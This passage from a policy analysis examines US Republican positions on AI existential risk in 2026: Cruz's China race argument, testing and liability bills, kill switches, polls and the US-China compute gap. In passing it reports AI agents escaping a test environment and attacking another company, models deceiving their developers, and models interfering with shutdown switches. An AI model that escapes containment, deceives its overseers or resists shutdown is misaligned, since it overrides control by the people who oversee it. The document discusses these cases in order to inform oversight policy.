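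He expects three kinds of loss if China wins, and the one he mentions most often concerns values. At a campaign event in Iowa in July 2026, he said that the winning country's values would "suffuse AI" (States Newsroom, *Sen. Ted Cruz calls for regulating kids’ use of AI chatbots*, 2026). In his view, a Chinese victory would put surveillance, espionage, propaganda and control into AI everywhere, while an American one would spread free speech, free markets and individual rights. He had posted a shorter version of this argument on June 22, which Townhall (2026) reproduced.

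The second loss is economic. Cruz told the Iowa audience that trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs would go to whichever country won. The third is military, and it became more prominent in September 2026, when he warned that the United States would lack the tools to defend itself if China pulled far ahead.

None of these is extinction, though a worldwide surveillance state could count as an existential risk in the broad sense if nobody could ever overthrow it. Cruz generally argues that Chinese control would be oppressive, not that it would be permanent. To show that losing the race is worse than a 10% chance of human extinction, he would need to argue either that Chinese control would be something like permanent or that the chance of extinction would be no lower if the United States slowed down. He attempts the second argument when he claims that China would carry on regardless.

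The argument about values is also stronger for chatbots than for superintelligence. A chatbot reflects choices by the company that trains it, such as which political questions it refuses to answer, and those choices may influence users around the world. But the argument assumes that developers can reliably put their values into a system. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic both said in 2026 that nobody yet knew how to do that for superintelligence. If they are right, an American superintelligence might not have American values.

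### Light-touch rules and the comparison with Europe

Cruz also wants what he calls a "light touch" approach to AI, which he defends mainly with the history of the internet. He made this case most fully at two conferences in September 2025, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *‘We Must Do Both’* summarizes. He said that President Bill Clinton and Congress agreed in the 1990s to regulate the young internet lightly, while Europe chose a "heavy-handed prior approval" system. The American and European Union (EU) economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50% larger. Cruz credited the difference to technology and the boom in shale oil and gas, and he sees AI as "a similar fork in the road".

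Cruz is right that the largest internet companies are mostly American and that American policy was deliberately permissive, but the rest of his comparison with Europe is weaker. The EU's main law on online services, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, forbade member states to make companies get authorization before providing them. Europe adopted stricter privacy rules in 1995, but its best-known privacy law took effect only in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant. Europe's many languages and smaller supply of venture capital probably also held its companies back.

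The figure of 50% also exaggerates how far Europe fell behind. It depends on the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro, and the gap is far smaller after adjusting for price differences. The American population has also grown much faster since 1993. Cruz himself names shale as one of the two main causes of the gap, and shale has nothing to do with how either side regulated the internet.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only growth, not safety. Congress could let the internet develop and correct its mistakes later because nobody expected the first bad mistake to be fatal. Cruz is trying to correct some of them now. His proposed Kids Off Social Media Act would bar children under 13 from social media accounts and stop companies from using algorithms to promote content to anyone under 17. He told the Iowa audience that he was working on a similar bill to let parents read their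 children's conversations with chatbots and decide whether their children can use them. These are sensible responses to harms that appeared under light regulation, but they depend on having time to respond.

### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025, Cruz introduced the first part of his program as a bill, the SANDBOX Act (Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Normalization and Diffusion by Oversight and Experimentation). It would let companies test and sell AI products without obeying certain federal rules. A regulatory "sandbox" lets a company try out a product under supervision and looser rules than usual. The Trump administration's action plan had recommended such sandboxes two months earlier.

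Cruz, in *Will AI’s Future be American?*, an opinion piece from the same month, explains most of the procedure:

1. A company that develops or uses AI identifies a federal regulation that gets in its way and asks the government to waive or modify it.
2. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would run the program, sends the request to the agency responsible for the rule.
3. If the government agrees, it signs a written agreement with the company that lasts two years.
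4. The company must still reduce risks to health and to consumers, and must regularly tell the agency about benefits and unexpected incidents.
5. Congress receives periodic reports on which rules the government waived or changed most often, and can then decide whether to change them for good.

The two years are renewable, up to a maximum of ten according to Xony's *Ted Cruz on Artificial Intelligence*, an anonymous summary of his record. Cruz stressed that companies with a waiver would still be subject to criminal, contract, child-safety and consumer-protection laws, and to tort law, under which people can sue over injuries. He also used this point against the states' own AI laws, which he called "needlessly duplicative and punitive".

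Cruz cited restrictions on electronic medical records as an example of harmful rules, which he said kept researchers from building AI tools that could save lives. He also mentioned Britain, where AI that helps doctors diagnose strokes had contributed to a threefold rise in the share of patients who regain their independence. Britain does use sandboxes in health care, but Cruz did not show that one had anything to do with the stroke tool. The medical records are a better example, since some rules do predate modern AI. A temporary waiver with reports to Congress is a fairly cautious way to find out which of those rules are worth keeping.

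Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the bill would make the public test subjects for products released without the usual protections. This objection is more serious when the waived rule covers a diagnostic tool, where a mistake can kill a patient, than when it covers a scheduling tool, where a mistake is a nuisance. A report to the agency comes only after the injury. Ten years is also a long time for something described as an experiment.

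The program might not favor small companies either, although Cruz presented it as an alternative to rules that only "Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists, can navigate". A company would need to find the right regulation, make a case against it and negotiate an agreement with the government, and large companies would presumably be better at all three.

The SANDBOX Act has little bearing on existential risk. It would have let companies seek waivers from federal rules, but no federal safety rule limited how a developer could train or release a frontier model. Trump had already revoked Biden's requirement to report safety tests. The bill would mostly have affected AI in fields that already had regulators, such as medicine and finance.

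On the dangers of AI, the committee's summary of Cruz's conference appearances in September 2025 mentions only the Take It Down Act. The title, "We Must Do Both", refers to speeding up AI and managing its risks. The risks Cruz had in mind at the time were fake sexual images and harm to children. Musk had given him the estimate of 10 to 20% six months earlier.

### The interviews of September 2026

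On Wednesday, September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Cruz appeared on *The View*, a daytime talk show on the ABC network. One of the hosts, Alyssa Farah Griffin, asked what the Senate would do about AI that might kill people within the decade. Cruz called Coxon's comments "highly disturbing" and recounted the conversation with Musk, including his own "Holy crap", according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). (TMZ dated that conversation to January, but the Tribune article had already quoted from it in 2025.)

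Cruz also said on ABC, probably in the same appearance, that he was preparing a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks" and discussing it with Klobuchar and Thune. One idea was to test the most capable models together with government experts. This account comes from 정 (2026), *'재앙적 AI 위험'...美 의회 "규제법 준비" vs 국방부 "과도한 조치*, a Korean article based on a Reuters report.

The second interview, with Dasha Burns of Politico, appeared on Thursday, September 10. RT en Español's *Si van a ser robots asesinos, que sean estadounidenses* (2026) describes it at length. RT is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in making an American senator look alarming, but its account closely matches Kovacic Gonzalez's where the two overlap.

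Burns mentioned that some American politicians had suggested a pause in AI development. Cruz replied that a pause was impossible because China would not stop. He said the Chinese were setting no safety limits and were going at full speed. According to Cruz, most technology leaders estimated the American lead at six months, and if a shutdown let China pull ahead, the United States would lack the tools to defend itself. He called that a terrible outcome and concluded that there had to be a "balance".

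Headlines focused on Cruz's remark about killer robots. Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, an opinion newsletter, gives the English wording: "I’d rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." In Kovacic Gonzalez's translation, Cruz first said there would be killer robots, but in RT's version he said "if", as he did on the podcast in 2025. RT's version is more likely to be right. Cruz was saying whose robots he would prefer, and probably wasn't predicting that there would be any.

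Nellis, a Democratic commentator who used to own an AI company, presented the sentence as Cruz's argument "in full" and accused him of wanting to let the industry do whatever it liked. But in the same interview, Cruz also told Burns that Coxon's post was scary to read, that there must be rules and limits if the risks of catastrophic harm are real, and that he was working with colleagues on ways to protect people. Nellis had a better point when he asked why American leaders were not trying to negotiate a pact with China. In his answer about the pause, Cruz assumed that China would keep going whatever the United States offered.

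Cruz's warning was about a complete shutdown. He evidently did not think every safety rule would give China the lead, since testing was one of the ideas for his own bill.

### A change of view or only of emphasis?

Cruz's later statements contradict his earlier ones less sharply than the quotations suggest. In 2023 he allowed that AI carried "some risks", and in 2026 he still made his concern conditional, saying there must be rules *if* the risks of catastrophic harm are real. The number he repeats is Musk's. He had also used the word "balance" in July 2026, before the warnings, when talking about chatbots for children.

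Still, Cruz once mocked the idea of a murderous robot and now treats it as a possibility that Congress should prepare for, so his position on whether the danger exists has really changed. The change is consistent with his reasoning in 2024, when he dismissed the danger because AI had never done such damage. Nothing close to extinction had happened by September 2026, but AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, which made loss of control less theoretical. Cruz had also blamed the warnings on self-interested entrepreneurs, a description that fits Coxon poorly because he gave up his shares by leaving.

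Cruz's record on legislation is better evidence of his position than his interviews are. In 2024 he opposed a bill by Thune that would have had a federal standards institute monitor dangerous uses of AI and given the Commerce Department power to enforce the rules. Aides told Roll Call that the bill Cruz was helping to write in September 2026 builds on similar legislation that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress. He had moved from fighting this approach to working on a version of it, although the senators had not published a text and he might have joined partly to keep it weak.

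On September 29 Cruz said on the Senate floor that he shared the concerns about AI safety. Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, so Cruz was openly disagreeing with the president about whether it was real. But he was speaking against a Democratic safety bill, which he opposed for familiar reasons. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave too much authority to a new safety board and to the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", apparently so that regulators would not have the last word on their own decisions. He also insisted that any federal standard deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and again described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

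Cruz's distrust of new agencies goes back at least to 2023, when he attacked proposals for an agency to "police computer code". His position on what government should do changed less than his view of the danger. He moved from opposing all new regulation, apart from narrow laws against visible harms, to accepting a limited law on catastrophic risk that would leave regulators with little discretion. However worried he was by what Coxon wrote, a pause would not fit within those limits. A duty to test models alongside government experts could, because unlike a pause it would not require American companies to stop building.

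## Republicans who want binding rules, and what Republican voters think

Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on September 29, 2025, that included the government testing Cruz discussed in September 2026. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Several other Republicans rejected Trump's "hoax" label that month, but most of them had not decided what government should do, and few went as far as Hawley.

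### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. It would work as follows:

1. The duties fall on anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a commercial AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). They begin when a developer takes steps to start the training run, long before any release.
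2. The developer must take part in the program and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy needs for it. This can include the code, the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which anyone would need to run a copy.
3. The department tests how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the system's own developers, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. Testers try to defeat the model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and the developer receives a formal report.
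4. Nobody may sell, release or otherwise give outsiders access to a covered system without meeting these duties. Violators pay at least $1 million a day.
5. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary sends Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight and then updates it every year. The plan must analyze the test results and recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI hardware. It must also assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence or "pose existential risks to humanity".
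6. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Most bills in Congress deal only with catastrophic risk, but this one addresses existential risk by name. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arrive.

However, the bill requires developers to let the government examine their models, but not to make them safe. A developer that cooperates may release its model whatever the tests show, without waiting for the results. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and stressed national security as the reason for it.

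The bill would hardly slow anyone down, so Cruz's objection about China mostly doesn't apply to it. Espionage is a better objection from the same point of view. A government office that held the weights of every leading American model would be a very attractive target for Chinese spies, and it would need to protect the weights at least as well as the companies do.

The bill's definition of loss of control is much broader than the usual one, which covers only systems that their makers cannot stop. The bill's definition covers any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". The July break-in at Hugging Face would clearly count, but so would a chatbot that fails to follow an instruction to answer in French. The broad definition does little harm while a finding leads only to a report. If Congress later made licenses depend on the tests, it would need a narrower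 one.

The threshold of 10^26 operations could also become outdated. It measures how much computing went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

In one respect, Hawley's bill goes further than the powers Trump considers sufficient. Its duty to participate applies to models that stay inside the company, which the export-control law that the administration used against Anthropic in June 2026 does not cover. Even so, government testers might not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

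### Hawley's investigation and his liability bill

Hawley opened an investigation in September. Basu described its subject as "existential risk", but Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) describes a narrower investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The breach is relevant to existential risk because it was a small example of loss of control, although it did limited damage.

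Hawley and Blumenthal used the summer's incidents to press congressional leaders for a vote on mandatory testing. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley was more diplomatic about the administration. He told Roll Call that he welcomed the fact that it was already doing some testing informally, and wanted to "firm it up" so that it would continue.

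On September 29, the day Trump announced the companies' voluntary accord, Hawley announced a second bill. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user who deploys an AI agent to commit crimes. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, names Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, as the other sponsor.

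The next day Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" in a Senate homeland security subcommittee. Sam Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said the invitation had come only the previous Friday. Hawley said, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His examples were an AI agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank.

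A victim may struggle to prove that a company was reckless, which roughly means that it knew of a serious risk and ignored it, because the victim would have to show what its engineers knew. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead, under which a developer pays for the damage however careful it was. Ohm also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the criminal part of Hawley's bill might not cover a repeat of that incident, and the victims would have to rely on the civil part.

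Ohm thought that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices could already do some of this. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was testing a similar idea with a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, Congress may need to add less to existing law than Hawley thinks.

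Liability is suited to the accidents Hawley described but not to extinction, so the testing bill is the part of his program that addresses existential risk. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, recommended stronger rules to the subcommittee, with compulsory evaluations inside companies while they develop models and use them internally. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works, so that investigators could trace what an agent did and why.

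Hawley had little support from the other Republicans on his subcommittee. Rick Scott of Florida repeated that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but did not want to fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida came closest to Hawley. She asked about transparency and how Congress might get companies to report incidents, but she spoke about fraud and harm to children rather than extinction.

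### Industry rules, kill switches and talks

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring from the Senate, firmly rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. He told Roll Call that companies needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves and what the consequences should be for breaking the rules, and that Congress "could codify some of them". His position is halfway between Hawley's and Trump's. It would use the companies' knowledge, but would also invite the regulatory capture that Cruz and David Sacks warn about.

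Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican in the House, proposed a more drastic bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would require powerful frontier models to have a kill switch that a person can activate, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown, a power that Hawley's testing bill does not give the government. Trump had also spoken in favor of a kill switch in April, so Moran was not breaking with him on that point.

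A kill switch is a sensible precaution as long as the model runs only on computers its developer controls, but the swarm Amodei described would not be limited to those computers. The switch would also fail if the model had learned to interfere with it, a behavior Hawley's program would look for. The two bills would therefore work better together.

Todd Young of Indiana asked for less than binding rules. On September 24 he wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to request formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported that Young was worried about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids, which are dangers of misuse. John Thune, who was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, said of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me",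 according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026).

### How many Republicans rejected the "hoax" label?

In the week of Trump's post, the news network MS NOW asked Republican members of Congress about it, and more than a dozen replied that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). MS NOW did not interview a random sample, so we can't infer what share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress agreed. The replies do show that the disagreement extended beyond Trump's usual critics in the party.

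The members quoted were not all making the same point:

| Republican | What he said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Thom Tillis (North Carolina) | "It's not a hoax" | The risk is real |
| Sen. John Kennedy (Louisiana) | AI could become like "an independent species" that no longer works for people | Loss of control is possible, perhaps on an existential scale |
| Rep. Ralph Norman (South Carolina) | He did not see the concerns as a hoax | The risk deserves attention |
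| Rep. Jeff Van Drew (New Jersey) | Lawmakers should not be "cavalier" | The risk deserves attention |
| Sen. Kevin Cramer (North Dakota) | Trump's was "the least popular position in America" | The position is bad politics |
| Sen. Josh Hawley (Missouri) and Rep. Nick Langworthy (New York) | Congress has a legitimate role in regulating AI | Government should act |

Only Kennedy described something close to an existential risk. Cramer's remark was about popularity and could have come from someone who thought the danger was imaginary. Of those in the table, only Hawley and Langworthy said what government should do, although Tillis had done so elsewhere. MS NOW noted that Republicans were struggling to decide their party's position.

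Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". On that reading, Trump denied a particular forecast rather than the risk itself, which would bring him closer to most of the members in the table. But Trump's post had also included "all other things bad" in the hoax, and even the researchers who frightened people most were not predicting that everyone would certainly be dead in ten years; Evan Hubinger had put the chance above 10%.

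A few days later another group of Republicans dismissed the warnings as self-interested. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz said much of what he had heard appeared to be "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Rick Scott recalled that companies had asked for regulation when he was governor of Florida, and he had concluded that they did not want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

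Scott also told Raw Story that nobody who has a family should build a technology that will kill that family. This is a fair moral criticism of people who believe their own work might be lethal, but a weaker reason to doubt them, because an engineer may think that rivals will build the technology anyway and that a more careful company should stay at the front. Coxon did quit, as Scott recommended.

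The two groups of Republicans disagree less than the headlines suggest. Cruz evidently believed that the danger might be real and that companies might also be exaggerating it for profit, since he had called Coxon's post disturbing two weeks before he complained of rent-seeking. Budd opposed slowing down because China would not, but he wanted the companies to focus their engineering on safety. Neither set of interviews shows how many Republicans hold each view, but together they suggest that few Republicans in Congress wanted to repeat Trump's claim in full, and that few had a law to propose instead.

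### Populists and their other complaints about AI

Some of the conservative opposition to AI companies comes from outside Congress. Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump in his first term, appeared on September 15 at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, which also featured Bernie Sanders. Bannon had signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. His position is much closer to Sanders's than to that of Hawley, whose testing bill would ban only the release of models whose developers refuse to cooperate.

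Populist conservatives distrust large technology companies for many reasons, most of them unrelated to extinction. Hawley has fought social media companies over what he considers censorship of conservatives, and he and Blumenthal have a separate bill, the GUARD Act, to shield children from chatbots. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee broke with Cruz in 2025 over state AI laws, partly to protect children and musicians. Politicians with any of these concerns may welcome a warning about human extinction as another reason to restrain the companies, whether or not they find it convincing.

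The same is true of voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a poll by the AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about job losses, including his own, and imagined a "train of self-driving trucks" on the interstate. Someone like him might well tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having thought about superintelligence.

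Republicans worry less than Democrats about some of these other harms. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 32% of employed Republicans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 50% of employed Democrats. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,840 registered voters, similarly found that Democrats were the most worried about employment.

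Data centers are a separate grievance. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed a new one in their area and 21% supported it. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered another AP-NORC poll in which concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the past year.

### What Republican voters say

The clearest party breakdown comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, just after Trump's "hoax" post. The document doesn't name the pollster, so some caution is warranted, and the 4-point margin of error is larger for each party alone. When asked what they prioritized most on AI, voters in the two parties barely differed, with 73% of Republicans choosing safety and 18% innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats.

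In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of how he handled AI. Another 42% were not sure about his AI policy, and only 18% disapproved. Many of them may not have known what the policy was, since 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% could not say.

Other polls gave respondents different choices. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between caution and competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give AP-NORC figures on the pace of development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a possible pause. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for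 AI safety, covers mandatory standards.

| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result among all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July 30 to August 4, 2025; 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favor, 16% against |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025; registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
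| AI Policy Institute | June 10 to 11, 2026; US voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% for standards, 14% for none |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | September 2026; adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The Fox News question is the most useful of these for judging Cruz's argument, because its case for speed matches his. Only one in five voters accepted that case, and majorities in every group that Balara described preferred caution. But the question did not make people choose between caution and losing to China, so someone could prefer caution while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, compared with eight in ten for human control.

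The 67% result on Verasight's pause question should get less weight than the number suggests, because the wording says that "some experts" have proposed the idea and mentions no drawbacks. The choice between mandatory standards and no regulation similarly leaves out voluntary standards, which Johnson and Trump favor. On a point relevant to Moran's bill, the AI Policy Institute found that voters across parties wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control.

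Republican and Democratic voters differ on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, voters overall split almost evenly, but six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently and six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate. Many Republicans might therefore support rules at home but not the international agreement that Amodei wanted as the third step of his plan. Cruz's argument is stronger against domestic rules without such an agreement, because they do nothing to slow China.

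Overall, Republican voters sound more cautious than Trump and Johnson, and closer to Thune or Tillis. They differ most from Trump and Johnson in their priorities, since most put safety ahead of innovation. It is less clear how many would support a particular law. In mid-September, 42% of Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy, so many could still have followed him if AI became an ordinary partisan issue.

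### Did AI move votes in November?

Before the election, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, expected politicians who took up the issue to reach voters outside their own party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

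Polls differed on which party had the advantage on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll published the day after Trump's "hoax" post. A week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage, and Quinnipiac had Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. Trump's post might have caused the change, but the pollsters also differ in their methods and questions. In the AP-NORC poll, few adults thought either party had an advantage.

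Voters can also sincerely hold a preference about AI without basing their vote on it. Quinnipiac asked voters which party they wanted to control the House in polls released on September 10 and September 29. The Democratic lead hardly changed, going from 11 points to 12, even though the warnings, Amodei's essay and the "hoax" post all received a great deal of attention in between.

There is no good evidence that AI changed the result in November, and these polls can't provide any because they all came before the election. Republicans had many other problems. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, found that Trump's net approval among Republicans and voters who lean Republican fell from 54 points in August to 43 in September, and suggested the war in Iran, gas prices and Trump's promise of $5,000 checks as possible causes. In the same survey, 38% of Americans named prices as the country's most important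 problem.

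## The race argument, step by step

Cruz's remark about American and Chinese killer robots is a short version of an argument with five premises:

1. The American lead over China in AI is short.
2. China will not slow down.
3. Rules would slow the United States.
4. Whoever leads gains decisive power and sets AI's values.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of haste.

If all five premises hold, the United States should keep building as fast as it can, even at some risk to humanity. Cruz's case depends on the last premise, which is the hardest to support with evidence because it compares two very different kinds of harm.

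### The lead in models and the lead in computing power

Cruz put the American lead at about six months, and most independent estimates are close to that. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a similar estimate in its *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But Business Today (2026) quotes a finding from Stanford University's yearly AI Index that the gap in performance "has effectively closed". The newest figure comes from Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter that relies on other people's reporting.

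| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed models and best freely downloadable ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Both countries' models, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Business Today, on the Stanford index | Top model of each country, March 2026 | 2.7% in performance |
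| Parekh | Both countries' models, November 2026 | 9 months, up from 3 to 6 |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from how people count. New models raise scores in jumps, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches that of an earlier American model exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting from the American model just above that score makes the gap look too small, while counting from the one just below makes it look too large. The alternative is to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and compare those. Stanford's 2.7% figure can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

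A single number can also hide large differences between abilities. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, soon ranked third in the world for general ability, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (2026). The American and British governments then tested its skill at cyberattacks, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). So the American lead is larger in at least one ability that matters for national security.

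The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 had about the same capacity as Horinger, and the record has doubled every seven months since. By this measure China is more than two years behind.

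Comparing single sites probably exaggerates the difference, because a country can spread its chips over many places. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total capacity of Chinese data centers at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. But those totals include data centers not used for AI, and Huawei's chips do less computing than Nvidia's with the same electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts only AI systems, put the United States' share of the world's performance at about 75% and China's at 15%. China is building power plants quickly, and Yew and Wen think this could narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). But more electricity would not solve China's shortage of chips. Somala and Bye expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing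 power as Nvidia, and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

McGuire argues that Chinese companies can stay within seven months with so much less because they depend on American technology. The White House said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it took from American models. In this method, called distillation, a company sends another company's model hundreds of thousands of questions or more and trains its own model on the answers. K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, which at least suggests distillation. Beijing calls the American accusations groundless.

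If McGuire is right, the short lead is weaker support for racing than it seems. Someone who copies the leader slows down when the leader does. China might well catch up after an American shutdown, as Cruz predicted, but to build a large lead Chinese companies would have to do the hardest research themselves, with much less computing power and nobody to copy. They have capable engineers and might manage it, but probably not at the speed at which they have been following. (Large sales of American chips to China would weaken this reply, as the Council on Foreign Relations has warned.)

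### China's warnings and China's speed

Cruz also said that the Chinese were going at full speed and setting no safety limits. His claim about speed was more accurate than his claim about limits. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, China's internet regulator first described loss of control in a safety framework of September 2024. The regulator could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior.

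A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. In November the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up the legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

The strongest warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. 青原 added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. This warning of existential risk from loss of control is much closer to Jacob Coxon's view than to Trump's.

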